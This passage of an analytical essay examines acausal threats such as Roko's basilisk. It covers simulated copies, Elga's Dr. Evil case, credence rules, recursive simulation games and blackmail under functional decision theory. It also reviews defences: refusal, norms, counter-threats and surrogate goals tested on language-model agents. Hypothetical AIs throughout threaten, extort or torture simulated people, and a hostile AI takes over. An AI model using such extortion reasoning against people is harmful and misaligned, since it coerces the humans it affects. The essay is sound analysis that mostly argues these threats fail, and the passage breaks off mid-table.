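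However, the AI might commit to punishing people in order to impress a different audience, such as other AIs. A rule like "punish everyone who ever defied me" might also cover people who had no way to know about it. Similarly, a gang might burn down every shop that hadn't paid, including one that never got the letter demanding money. The AI's punishment could be terrible for people who couldn't predict it, and being unable to predict it wouldn't protect them.

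Still, an AI that thought about its rule would have good reason to exempt them, since punishing them uses resources and the other AIs would understand why it spared them. Exempting the ignorant can be risky if people can pretend to be ignorant, but nobody can easily fake having acted decades before the AI existed. The danger is that an AI might commit to its rule before thinking of this, and Kokotajlo's argument gives some reason to fear such haste. Even then, the rule would harm the people it covered without successfully threatening them, because it didn't influence what they did.

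Such an AI might not threaten people who are alive at the same time, either. One reader of the 2025 post asked why an AI should bargain for a share when it could take whatever it wanted. The writer agreed that a superintelligence facing humanity would just take what it wanted, and said that commitment races concern AIs too far apart to fight, such as a friendly one and a hostile one on opposite sides of the universe.

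People could still enter a race later by learning to predict the other side. In the post's example, a happy civilisation in 2050 has a friendly superintelligence that simulates other ways history might have gone. In half of these histories, an AI that cares only about making paperclips has taken over. Researchers study this AI and discover that it knows some civilisations will simulate it. It warns them that it, or something like it elsewhere in the universe, will one day simulate them too, and will torture them if they haven't made enough paperclips. They check its code, find that it would follow through, and start making paperclips. Before they ran the simulation, they were in the position of Slepnev's human, and the paperclip AI had nothing to gain by threatening them. They lost that advantage by reading its code before settling how they would respond.

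## Can simulated copies of the person supply the missing link?

A future AI might run simulated copies of someone who lived in 2026, each with her memories and convinced that the year is 2026, and punish the copies that don't help it. If she can't tell whether she is the original or a copy, she may decide to help in case she is a copy.

This is probably the best attempt to make the threat work on somebody who can't model the AI. If she is a copy, helping will cause the AI to spare her. That is an ordinary causal reason to help, so she doesn't need to predict how the AI thinks, prove anything about its code, or adopt an unusual decision theory. A participant in the online discussion *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* similarly says that simulations could make trade possible even between agents who follow causal decision theory.

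### Two threats that arrive with a message

Stuart Armstrong posed the best-known version in 2010. Dave is guarding a boxed AI, which can communicate only through a text terminal and has failed to persuade him to release it. As he gets up to leave, it threatens to create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years unless he lets it out. Each copy will begin in the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, relive his experiences since then, and be tortured only if it also refuses to release the AI. The AI then asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the box.

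Dave has to choose without knowing whether he is the original or a copy. If he is a copy, he can't release anything and his choice affects only what happens to him, but if he is the original, his choice may affect everybody on Earth.

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2004) had already described a similar threat with the roles reversed. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon when he gets a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, who sits in a replica of the base and is reading the same letter. The Force will torture Dup unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

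Dr. Evil might answer that he doesn't care what happens to duplicates. Elga thinks this misses the problem, because Dr. Evil no longer knows that he isn't the duplicate. Both men remember Dr. Evil's childhood, and only one of them had it. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should be exactly as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr. Evil, and should therefore surrender. (He isn't entirely comfortable with this, since Dr. Evil could have protected himself by making duplicates of his own and arranging to torture any that surrendered.)

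In both stories the target receives a message, but a person today receives none. Dr. Evil learns from the letter what the Force wants and that the duplicate exists. This ordinary letter also creates backward dependence. His conduct depends on what the Force has really done, because an honest Force that had made no duplicate would not have written to him. Dave's evidence is weaker, because a bluffing AI would type the same words. Armstrong addresses this with a version in which Dave knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy.

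### How likely is it that she is a copy?

Elga's conclusion about Dr. Evil rests on a principle of indifference: if several people in the same world are in states that feel exactly alike, each should give equal credence (degree of belief) to being any of them. He argues for this with a case in which researchers toss a coin while a man called Al sleeps. The coin has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate Al whichever way it lands. In the morning, Al and the duplicate wake up with indistinguishable experiences.

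Elga makes three claims about what Al should think when he wakes. His credence in heads should be 10%. It should still be 10% if he learns that he is Al, because the coin had no effect on the duplication. And it should be 10% if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Write HA for "heads, and I am Al", TD for "tails, and I am the duplicate", and so on. The last two claims then become

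P(HA) / [P(HA) + P(TA)] = 10%

P(HA) / [P(HA) + P(TD)] = 10%

so P(TA) and P(TD) must be equal. Tails has a 90% chance overall, which gives each of them 45%. HA has to be one-ninth of TA, or 5%, and that leaves 5% for HD. Al should therefore be 50% confident that he is Al.

The third claim is the controversial one. Elga defends it by imagining that the researchers let only one of the two wake up: Al if the coin landed heads, and the duplicate if it landed tails. Elga argues that somebody would wake up feeling like this either way, so waking up is no evidence about how the coin landed. This looks slightly circular. If Al were already 90% sure that he was the original, waking up would be good evidence for heads, and his credence in heads should rise from 10% to 50%. It stays at 10% only if he already regards the two identities as equally likely. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil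 with indifference?*, objects to such principles more generally, arguing that they usually confuse risk with uncertainty and tend to become incoherent in paradoxical cases.

Elga's principle favours the threat, but even if it is right, it applies only to observers in the same possible world. A wider version would cover everyone in an indistinguishable state in any possible world. Elga calls that version absurd because it would require you to take the idea that you are a brain in a vat as seriously as the idea that you are not. Unlike Dr. Evil, who knows that his world contains a duplicate of him, a person in 2026 first has to decide how likely it is that her world contains, or will contain, an AI that runs copies of her.

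Let *s* be her credence that such an AI will exist and run *N* copies of her. One approach, the within-world rule, leaves *s* alone and divides it equally among the *N* + 1 people who would share her experiences. Her chance of being a copy is then

*sN* / (*N* + 1)

Another approach, the observer-weighting rule, also gives a world more weight the more people it contains who share her experiences. The world with the AI gets a weight of *s*(*N* + 1) and the world without it gets 1 − *s*. These add up to 1 + *sN*, of which the copies account for *sN*, so her chance of being a copy is

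*sN* / (1 + *sN*)

For Dr. Evil, *s* and *N* are both 1, so both rules give one half. But the rules give different answers when *s* is small and *N* is large. The table shows her chance of being a copy if *s* is one in a million.

| Copies the AI would run | Within-world rule | Observer-weighting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005% | 0.0001% |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 50% |
| 1 billion | 0.0001% | 99.9% |

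Under the within-world rule, her chance of being a copy cannot exceed *s*. If she cares only about herself, helping makes sense only if the punishment would be more than a million times worse for her than helping. Under the observer-weighting rule, with a billion copies, the punishment only has to be slightly worse than helping.

Philosophers disagree about the two rules because they disagree about a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first waking. Elga argued in 2000 that when she wakes, her credence in heads should be one-third, because two of the three possible awakenings follow tails. David Lewis answered that it should be one-half, because she already knew the coin was fair and has learned nothing new since. The observer-weighting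 rule generalises Elga's answer, and the within-world rule fits Lewis's. The observer-weighting rule is also called "generalised thirding" and "the self-indication assumption" (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*).

Both answers have awkward consequences. In his best-known objection to observer-weighting, Nick Bostrom imagines a philosopher who tells physicists not to bother testing a theory, because it predicts a trillion times as many observers as its rival and so is almost certainly true. On the other side, Kovařík and colleagues describe a game in which a fair coin decides whether there are one or two rounds. One version of the halfer view implies that a player who knows she is in the first round should put the chance of a second at only one third, even though the coin is fair.

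Whichever rule she uses, *s* should count only AIs that would punish her copies for refusing. An AI might simulate the 2020s for many other reasons. The discussion of simulations and trade mentions entertainment and social science that explores alternative histories. Refusing wouldn't endanger a copy of her in one of those simulations.

### Does the real AI affect her answer?

Her 99.9% chance of being a copy comes from two numbers that she supplied herself. She would have chosen the same numbers, and been just as frightened, if the AI built in 2040 ran no copies. The AI can therefore get the same help by bluffing, and save a great deal of computing power.

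If the AI does run the copies, then most people with her experiences are copies, and they are right to be afraid. But their fear is useless to the AI, because a copy who gives her savings to an AI company is only moving simulated money to a simulated company. Only the original's help could have brought the AI into existence sooner, and the original has already acted by the time the AI can run any copies.

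The AI could tell the copies what it wants because they, unlike the original, are within its reach. But a copy who had received a hint would no longer be in the same state as the original. Anyone who found a genuine hint would know that she was in a simulation. The AI could threaten her, but this would be an ordinary threat against a simulated person, and it would not affect the woman in 2026. To keep the original in doubt about whether she is a copy, the AI has to give the copies exactly the experiences she had, and those contain no information about its policy. The copies therefore make the same decision whether the AI will punish them or let them all go.

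Carrying out the threat also takes more resources as the number of copies grows. Suppose the original's help is worth 1,000 times as much to the AI as the resources needed to run and punish one copy. Punishing a billion copies then uses resources worth a million times her help. Even if nobody would help without the threat, a policy of carrying it out would leave the AI worse off unless fewer than about one target in a million refused. The AI would much prefer that people assume it will run a billion copies than actually run them. The same is true of the alien who controls an AI.

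This argument shows that the AI has no good reason to run the copies, but an AI might still run them out of spite or by mistake. Someone who accepts the observer-weighting rule and assumes a billion copies would have to put *s* at about one in a trillion to bring her chance of being a copy down to 0.1%. It is hard to be that sure of anything about AIs that don't exist yet. Setting aside rival simulators with the opposite demand, she could therefore reasonably remain afraid even if she understands that a sensible AI would bluff. She would then be afraid that an AI might run the copies even though it gains nothing from her fear by doing so.

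### Could her reasoning match the AI's?

The best reply is that her credence has a basis. She arrives at *s* by asking what a superintelligence would do, and a superintelligence deciding whether to run copies asks the same question. If superintelligences all reason alike, when one decides to run copies, nearly all do. A person who was good at estimating how many run copies would then be responding, indirectly, to the decision of the one she will actually face.

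This would be a real link if she could make the estimate. But the observer-weighting rule that makes the threat frightening also makes her conduct barely depend on the answer. If half of all superintelligences would run a billion copies of her, her chance of being a copy is 99.9999998%. If only one in a million would, it is 99.9%. She presumably helps in both cases. Her behaviour would depend on the truth only if she could tell one in a million from one in a trillion, and nobody can estimate the conduct of unbuilt AIs that finely.

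Under the within-world rule, she would at least respond to the difference between half and one in a million. A superintelligence may know which is closer to the truth, but she would have to work it out by reasoning alone, with no AI to observe. People who have thought hard about such questions disagree. In the discussion of simulations and trade, one participant argues that nobody can be very sure acausal trade happens at all without a satisfactory formal solution to decision theory. Another thinks that someone who had studied the matter long enough could be fairly confident that it does.

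Her correlation with her copies is much stronger, and it is easy to mistake for a correlation with the AI. If the copies are good, they decide as she did. An AI could use them to find out how she would have behaved, but she learns nothing about the AI from this.

### Would the copy decide as she did?

Everything above assumes perfect copies. An AI in 2040 would have to build its copies from whatever records survived, such as emails, photographs and bank statements. Park and colleagues' simulations had better material and still couldn't predict what people would do with real money. A superintelligence might do far better, but it still couldn't recover a thought that she never told anyone and that left no other trace.

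If the copies are inaccurate, some will refuse although the original helped, and others will help although she refused. The AI could then be torturing copies of its own supporters. If the copies are perfect and the AI knows from its records that the original refused, it also knows that every copy will refuse. No copy can escape by deciding to help, because a copy that helped would not be a perfect copy of someone who refused.

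Gaps in the records also affect the argument that she might be a copy, because Elga's principle requires the original and the copy to have the same apparent memories. The AI could fill the gaps with invented memories, and a copy wouldn't notice. But Elga assumes Dr. Evil is confident that nobody can fabricate memories from scratch. Dr. Evil can therefore trust his memories as a record of Dr. Evil's life, and doubts only whether he is the one who lived it. Someone who thinks an AI may have invented her memories has to doubt much more, including whether she remembers the world correctly.

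Elga distinguishes two kinds of scepticism. If you know that your world contains several people in your exact state, you have no reason to assume that you are any particular one of them. But he thinks you may reasonably give very little credence to the hypothesis that most of your beliefs about the world are false, even though you can't rule it out. The more an AI has to invent to make its copies, the closer they come to the second case. This won't satisfy everyone who accepts observer-weighting, because a small credence multiplied by a billion copies may still be large.

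### Is her copy's suffering a selfish concern?

If she somehow knew she was the original, she would not fear waking up in the AI's computer, because she would know that the person being tortured was someone else. She might still care about the copies, but her concern would be moral, like concern for a stranger or perhaps an identical twin. Someone as selfish as Dr. Evil would have no trouble ignoring them.

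If a selfish person is unsure whether she is a copy, she has a reason to care about the copies' pain, because it might be hers. The threat can therefore work only on someone who has this uncertainty or who already cares about the copies for their own sake.

Some views of personal identity would give her a selfish reason even without this doubt. If surviving means that someone in the future has her memories and character, then copies that start from her state in 2026 might continue her life as well as her own body does. She would then face one ordinary future and a billion terrible ones. If surviving requires the same body or brain, none of the copies is her, even if they share her memories.

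A moral concern for the copies doesn't depend on which rule she uses to estimate her chance of being one. With *s* at one in a million and *N* at a billion, the expected number of copies is *sN*, or 1,000, and an altruist might reasonably count all of them. The within-world rule can therefore reassure a selfish person while leaving a kind one quite worried. For the AI, though, kindness has the same effect as fear, because either can make the original help and neither varies with whether the AI really runs the copies.

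### When both sides can watch the simulation

Simulated copies can link two agents in a different setting. Kovařík and colleagues consider two AIs about to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. A device takes their code, simulates the game, and shows both of them the result. If this happens only once, the AIs still defect, because after seeing the simulation they know that they are real and that nothing they do now can affect the other's choice.

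The simulated AIs could also have this device, as could the AIs they simulate. To stop this from going on forever, the device has a 1% chance of not running another simulation each time. An AI that has to choose may have seen a long series of simulated games, but it doesn't know whether someone else is watching it. If someone is, its choice will appear on their screen.

Suppose each AI cooperates if everyone in the simulations it has seen cooperated, and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, two AIs that follow this rule get $10 each. An AI considering defecting has only a 1% chance of being real and getting $15. In the other 99% of cases, the AIs watching it see the defection and defect themselves, and so on up to the real pair, who get $1 each. Defecting is therefore worth 0.01 × $15 + 0.99 × $1, or $1.14. With these payoffs, cooperation is stable whenever the chance of running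 another simulation is at least 36%.

The main theorem is that this game is strategically equivalent to one that the same players repeat indefinitely. The deepest simulation finishes first, so it corresponds to the first round, and the real game corresponds to the last. Let *p* be the chance of another simulation. The chance that exactly *k* simulations come before the real game is then *p*^*k*(1 − *p*). In a repeated game where each round counts *p* times as much as the one before, a round that follows *k* others has this same weight.

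Kovařík and colleagues can therefore apply the "folk theorem" for repeated games. If *p* is high enough, any achievable average payoffs can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. These equilibria can be unfair. For example, one AI could insist on defecting while the other cooperates whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten. With *p* at 99%, the exploited AI would average about $9 and the other about $10.50. The exploited AI would accept this because resisting would leave it with about $1.

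So copies can support extortion without any controversial decision theory, since each AI is only worried that another will see what it does. The dispute about credence rules also mostly disappears, because by the time an AI has to choose, it knows how many simulations it has seen. Observer-weighting and the most natural version of the within-world rule then both give it a 1% chance of being real.

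Several of the theorem's assumptions fail for a person in 2026. The most important is that both sides watch the same simulation. Each AI sees how the other behaved in it before choosing, so its choice can depend on what the other is really like. A person in 2026 has no such simulation to watch, so she lacks this information about the other side.

The theorem also assumes that simulated agents can't tell they're simulated. Kovařík and colleagues think this is easy to arrange in simple cases. Two people who want to match each other's charitable donations could each give a trusted third party a short program that reads a list of numbers and returns an amount. But if the programs had to send the money from real online bank accounts, the third party would have to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems. To fool a copy of a person, an AI would have to replicate her bank, her friends, her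 street and anything else she might check. Kovařík and colleagues also point out that an AI might know all about the simulations and be unsure only whether it was in one, whereas a human who learned she was in a simulation would have to revise her whole picture of the world.

In the theorem, the simulated agents care only about what happens in the real world. Kovařík and colleagues observe that Elga's threat of torture doesn't influence such an agent. Someone who gives money purely to save lives is fairly similar. If she is a copy, her donation saves nobody and her refusal harms no real person, so she can decide as though she were the original. The theorem doesn't cover most people, who also care about being tortured themselves and are therefore easier to frighten.

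Finally, Kovařík and colleagues expect agents to use such a device only by choice, since each player has to hand its decision to an agent that the device can simulate. They think players would do this only if they expected to gain, which is their main reason for hoping that the unfair equilibria won't matter much in practice. A person whose copies appear in a future AI's simulation hasn't agreed to be simulated and can't refuse. But two AIs whose owners both agreed to use the device could meet all of these conditions.

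## Which proposed defences depend on the link?

People have proposed several defences against acausal threats, including flat refusal and threatening the AI in return. Some work only if the forward link from the person to the AI exists. Others work by breaking backward dependence, which doesn't exist if people's conduct doesn't vary with the AI's real policy. A defence might still help against an AI that punishes people by mistake or out of spite, and it might comfort someone who is afraid.

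### Refusing to give in

In the LessWrong discussion *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, one commenter recommends ignoring acausal blackmail, as you would ordinary blackmail, because no rational agent will try it if it doesn't work on you. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the standard example, mechanical blackmail. It has the same structure as the earlier market-crash problem, but the smaller sums make it easier to see how accurate the blackmailer has to be.

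A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, and publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only the target can stop it, by sending her $1,000 within 24 hours. She predicts him perfectly and runs the program only if she expects him to pay.

| What the target would do | Does she run the program? | Target's result | Blackmailer's result |
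|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Yes | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Refuse | No | $0 | $0 |
| Refuse, but she wrongly expects him to pay | Yes | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |

Causal decision theorists pay here too once the letter arrives, and so do evidential ones, which is why the blackmailer targets them. A functional decision theorist refuses even after receiving the letter. He asks what would happen if his decision procedure output "refuse", and concludes that the blackmailer would have foreseen it and left him alone.

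The last row can occur only if she makes mistakes. Suppose she wrongly expects a refuser to pay with probability *e*. Refusing then loses $1,000,000 × *e* on average, and paying loses $1,000, so refusing is better if *e* is below 0.1%. At 0.09%, Yudkowsky and Soares's agent refuses and loses $900 on average. At a slightly higher error rate, it pays. (They give 0.011% as an example of the higher rate, but this is presumably a slip for 0.11%.)

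The worse the threatened harm is compared with the demand, the more accurate the threatener's predictions have to be for refusing to be the better policy. If the punishment were a billion times worse than giving in, refusing would be better only if the threatener mistook fewer than one in a billion refusers for people who would give in. This assumes, like the original example, that the threatener targets everyone who would give in.

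Refusal therefore needs a strong forward link. The target doesn't need to understand the threatener, because anyone can follow the rule "don't give in to threats" without knowing how a superintelligence thinks. The AI may not need the target's source code either. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares modelling someone's decision procedure to judging them by their reputation, and ordinary records can preserve a reputation.

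### Should you refuse once the letter has arrived?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper on functional decision theory for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines that you could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar and would never face a similar choice again. He thinks you should obviously pay. Being the sort of person who refuses might have prevented the blackmail, but he writes that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table" once it has happened.

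He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He also complains that functional decision theory requires an agent to suppose that a mathematical function gives a different answer from the one it does, and that nobody has a good account of what would follow from an impossible supposition. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) later presented the theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

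Schwarz's main objection is weaker against the case for refusing a future AI. In his example, the blackmailer has already acted, whereas a person in 2026 chooses before the AI has done anything. The record of her choice may causally influence the AI's policy, and even a causal decision theorist can count that influence as a reason to refuse. One person's refusal would barely affect a policy aimed at millions, but the AI might consider people individually.

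Schwarz also argues that people can resist blackmail without a new decision theory. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse even if they follow causal decision theory, and a blackmailer who knows this has no reason to threaten them. Roko, who sided with the mob with pitchforks, seems to have been such a person.

Another of Schwarz's examples bears on whether the AI would carry out its threat. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man might well not exist, so it recommends that he have them. An AI that punishes people so that they will have created it reasons in much the same way. If the advice to the man is absurd, a sensible AI would presumably ignore similar advice.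 The man has a stronger reason to follow the advice than the AI does, because he and his father faced the same decision, while the AI and the people before it faced different ones.

The right response may also depend on how the predictor works. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that you should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the prediction relies on ordinary statistical patterns. Neal thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating your thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, you then couldn't tell whether you were the real participant or the simulated one, so even causal decision theory would recommend taking one box.

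The same reasoning gives a causal reasoner a reason to refuse blackmail, but only if he already expects to refuse. If the blackmailer simulates her target reading the letter, a reader who refuses may be the simulation, and his refusal stops her from sending the real letter. A reader who is certain he would refuse can conclude that he is the simulation, since the real man would never receive a letter. But a reader who expects to pay thinks he is as likely to be real as simulated. If he is real, refusing would cost him $1,000,000, so he has a reason to pay.

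### Can people commit to refusing?

One objection is that people don't refuse reliably enough to deter threats. In *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a commenter responds to the advice to simply ignore blackmail by saying that a near-perfect predictor would make a threat only if it had calculated some chance of success.

*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* presents functional decision theory as a general promise to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. It tests this promise with a version of the philosopher Will MacAskill's Bomb problem. You must take one of two transparent boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, while taking the right one will only cover your living room in glitter. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb in the left box because it expected you to take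 the right one.

If you had made the promise, you would take the left box even though it would kill you, because a policy of taking the left box almost always means finding it empty. The post argues that people can make such promises, much as they can decide at night to get up early the next morning. It says that whether anyone could keep one in a case this extreme is an empirical question.

Perfect resolve isn't always necessary. Suppose a threatener gains *B* when the target gives in and loses *C* when it punishes a refusal, and the target would never help without a threat. If she gives in with probability *g*, threatening her is worthwhile only if

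*gB* > (1 − *g*)*C*

or, rearranged, *g* > *C* / (*B* + *C*). Somebody who gives in one time in ten is safe if her help is worth less than nine times what the punishment takes. If it is worth 100 times as much, she is safe only if she gives in less than about 1% of the time. The objection is therefore serious when punishment is cheap, as it might be for a superintelligence.

But the calculation assumes that the target responds to a real threat. If a nervous person can't tell an AI that would punish her from one that is bluffing, she is no better a target than a resolute person, no matter how often she gives in.

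Without backward dependence, then, refusal has little to deter, though it still saves the person her money. It could also help if the AI mistakenly thought that people had been able to detect its policy, because the AI could see from a clear record of refusals that punishing them gained nothing. Refusing an AI that doesn't exist yet is much easier than taking a box with a bomb in it, since she only has to carry on with her life.

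### Not thinking about it

Roko thought that an AI would especially target people who had considered his argument. If so, the simplest defence is never to consider it. This removes a person's idea of the AI from the causal graph, so the AI's threat can't influence what she does.

The defence is awkward in practice because anyone who decides to use it has already come across the idea, and can only stop developing it further. Other people can use the defence for those who haven't come across the idea by keeping it from them, as Yudkowsky tried to do with the LessWrong ban.

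The ban failed by this standard because the publicity exposed far more people to the idea than would have read the original thread. It also suggested that someone knowledgeable considered the argument dangerous, which could alarm anxious people.

Roko's post contained no information about any real AI's policy, so even a completely successful ban would have protected readers from little except distress. Yudkowsky feared that an unknown variant might work. Such a variant would have to give readers real information about a threatener, and a ban on discussing threats in general is a rather indirect way to keep them from finding it.

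Distress was a real problem, though. Raemon was still meeting frightened newcomers every month in 2023, which shows that the ban hadn't kept the idea away from the people most likely to suffer from it. The ban had ended about eight years earlier, so it can't be entirely to blame for their fear. Raemon took nearly the opposite approach and gave them an explanation.

Critch noted in the same year that several people had told him of acquaintances whose mental health had suffered from thinking about acausal trade. He blamed the way people usually present the topic, focusing on the worst possible trades. If he is right, a clear explanation should help more than silence. Someone who can't stop thinking about punishment may still do well to leave the subject alone, but the reason would be her own peace of mind.

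Avoidance makes more sense for someone who could acquire real information. If the researchers in the paperclip story had decided not to look at the hostile AI's code, its policy couldn't have affected what they did. People with very capable AI assistants might one day face a similar choice, and not looking could be good advice for them.

### Rival threateners

One AI might punish people for not helping to create it, but another might punish them for helping its rival, and a third for something unrelated. *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* compares this to a problem with Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Many possible gods make different demands, and you have no obvious way to know which one to obey.

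The defence works only if the opposing threats nearly cancel. Let *p* be the chance of an AI that punishes people who don't help it, and *p*′ the chance of one that punishes people who do. Suppose both punishments are *H* times as bad as the sacrifice involved in helping. A selfish person then has a reason to help if

(*p* − *p*′) × *H* > 1

If *H* is a million, a difference of more than one in a million between *p* and *p*′ is enough to stop the threats from cancelling. If *p* is 1%, *p*′ therefore has to match it to within about one part in 10,000.

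It would be a remarkable coincidence if the opposing incentives balanced. Existing is useful for almost any goal, whereas wanting to punish people who helped some other AI requires a more specific motive. Many people have also heard of Roko's basilisk, but hardly anyone has heard of its opposites. Even AIs with different final goals might share an interest in rewarding people who speed up AI development.

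However, a person can't estimate the imbalance either. She doesn't know which AIs are likely to exist or what they would want from her, and trying to help one could easily make another more likely. An AI that loses its chance to exist because she helped a rival has as much reason to object as the rival has to be grateful. Some AIs may also value human welfare and dislike a person who gave in to extortion. She might therefore reasonably be unsure of both the size and the sign of *p* − *p*′.

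I think the cancellation argument is a good reason not to act on the original threat, but it doesn't completely remove the problem. Being unsure which way the balance tips doesn't make her best estimate exactly zero, and with a large enough *H* even a tiny estimate can dominate her other considerations. She then has to decide whether to base her decisions on very small, badly supported probabilities. Pascal's wager raises the same difficulty, which isn't specific to acausal reasoning.

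The defence that imaginary rival AIs balance each other's threats doesn't depend on the link in either direction. It is strongest when the person has no information about any particular AI. If she could examine one and confirm that it would exist and punish her, its imaginary rivals would no longer balance its threat. Even without backward dependence, the argument can still reassure her that fear alone doesn't determine what she should do.

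### Norms among advanced agents

Shared norms could also offer protection. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch expects distant civilisations to settle on such norms, and he thinks they would include respect for boundaries, which means getting someone's consent before crossing into their home, computer network or mind. On this view, civilisations should also get our consent before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves.

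Civilisations could support these norms by refusing to deal with those that break them. An AI that tortured people for failing to create it might then lose the cooperation of other advanced agents. That loss could make punishment a bad policy even if it otherwise benefited the AI slightly.

A norm against extortion can work only if the AIs or civilisations are able to reason about one another. Humans don't need to predict any of them, so someone who had never heard of acausal trade could still benefit from the norm.

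It is less clear that the norm would exist. Extortion looks like a poor basis for general agreement, because carrying out a threat wastes resources and hurts somebody. But a threat that always succeeds never has to be carried out, so the waste alone doesn't rule out extortion. Very powerful agents also need cooperation less and might prefer rules that favour them. The earlier result about agents watching simulations of each other allowed some quite unfair equilibria.

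Critch strongly suspects that norms aren't compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically, and points out that humans often break the norms they have. Still, shared norms could help against an AI that punishes people from its past to impress other AIs, where a person's ignorance doesn't help. If its audience disapproved, the AI would have no reason to do it.

### Threatening the AI in return

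A person could also try to deter the AI with a threat of her own. *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* credits this idea to Rolf Nelson, and another LessWrong discussion, *Could Roko's basilisk acausally bargain with a paperclip maximizer?*, dates it to 2007, three years before Roko's post.

In one commenter's version, people commit to creating thousands of AIs that will simulate the whole situation and punish any simulated AI that tortures a simulated being. A hostile AI considering torture must then worry that it is in one of the simulations. The commenter suggests that this could make even an AI that cares only about paperclips behave like a benevolent one.

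Another participant found the plan ethically troubling because it involves creating intelligent beings to punish them if they misbehave. This is uncomfortably close to what people fear from the basilisk.

*Could Roko's basilisk acausally bargain with a paperclip maximizer?* describes a gentler version that uses rewards, in which a friendly AI simulates many unfriendly ones and gives some of the universe to those that spare humanity. A paperclip maximiser might reason that it could be in such a simulation, and that sparing one solar system would mean giving up very little, since the Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If sparing humanity meant giving up one star's worth of paperclips and the reward were a billion stars' worth, the AI would expect to gain by sparing humanity as long as it thought the chance of being rewarded was even slightly above one in a billion.

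In the comments, Radford Neal pointed out that the paperclip maximiser's reasoning is entirely causal. If it is in a simulation, sparing the humans causes the friendly AI to make real paperclips. Only the friendly AI's decision to set up the arrangement seems to require acausal reasoning.

The paperclip maximiser has to believe that people would build the enforcer, and the more likely it considers this, the better the proposal works. It can look for evidence in the historical record, so the defence depends on the forward link. But a hostile AI that has taken over knows that people in its own world failed to build a friendly one. It has to judge whether, had they succeeded, they would have spent resources on behalf of people in a history that went differently.

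People who make a counter-threat therefore need a reason to follow through, just as the AI does. Once they have built a friendly AI and are safe, it is unclear why they should simulate hostile ones. An updateless reasoner could reply that the policy was worth having from the beginning, but most people aren't updateless reasoners, and a hostile AI that could predict them well might notice this.

The proposal also shares the weaknesses of other arguments from small probabilities. Someone else might simulate AIs and punish them for sparing humans. Even if the friendly AI keeps its promises, it might have to divide the universe among too many AIs to offer any of them much. And the hostile AI might make commitments of its own, which would bring back the problem of commitment races.

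If people's conduct doesn't depend on the AI's policy, a sensible AI won't try to extort them, so a counter-threat has no extortion to deter. It could still discourage an AI from harming people for other reasons, such as wanting their solar system for paperclips, which was its original use. But a person who is merely worried about Roko's basilisk can't create thousands of AIs to enforce a counter-threat, and an empty promise to do so wouldn't deter an AI that predicted her well.

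### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal gives threateners a harmless target rather than trying to prevent threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2017 proposal by Tobias Baumann and explains it using the example of an AI agent that makes decisions for a businessman.

Suppose a competitor threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking the businessman unless he leaves the local market. The businessman could make his agent care as much about stopping the competitor from burning $100 as about stopping the adverts. The competitor could then threaten to burn the money instead, which would be exactly as likely to make the agent give in and would cost the same $100. But if the agent refused and the competitor followed through, the businessman would lose nothing.

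The competitor must believe that the agent has the surrogate goal. The competitor also needs a reason to choose the harmless threat, since both threats work equally well. The businessman could provide one by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against what he really values. Unlike a policy of never giving in, a surrogate goal doesn't make the threatener worse off, so the threatener has less reason to resist it. The businessman may still have to leave the market, because a surrogate goal only reduces the harm from threats that fail, not the losses from threats that succeed.

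Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether they could give this goal to language-model agents. They wrote 101 scenarios with help from GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours about him or to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version in which the threatener would do something irrelevant, such as spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

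An agent with a successful surrogate goal should give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it originally gave in to the normal one. It should continue to ignore pointless threats, and it shouldn't start protecting banknotes in everyday life. To estimate how often a model gave in, the researchers sampled 20 responses to each scenario. They compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
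- Fine-tuning gave the model further training on examples of the right responses.
- A three-step procedure asked the model to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the normal threat it replaced, and respond to the translation. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the model didn't know at the last step that the original threat was harmless.
- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model fine-tuned for the translation.

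The researchers used another 1,216 scenarios to test whether the models behaved differently when money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The last column below gives rough estimates of how much the probability of protecting the money changed.

| Method | Response to surrogate threats | Change when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
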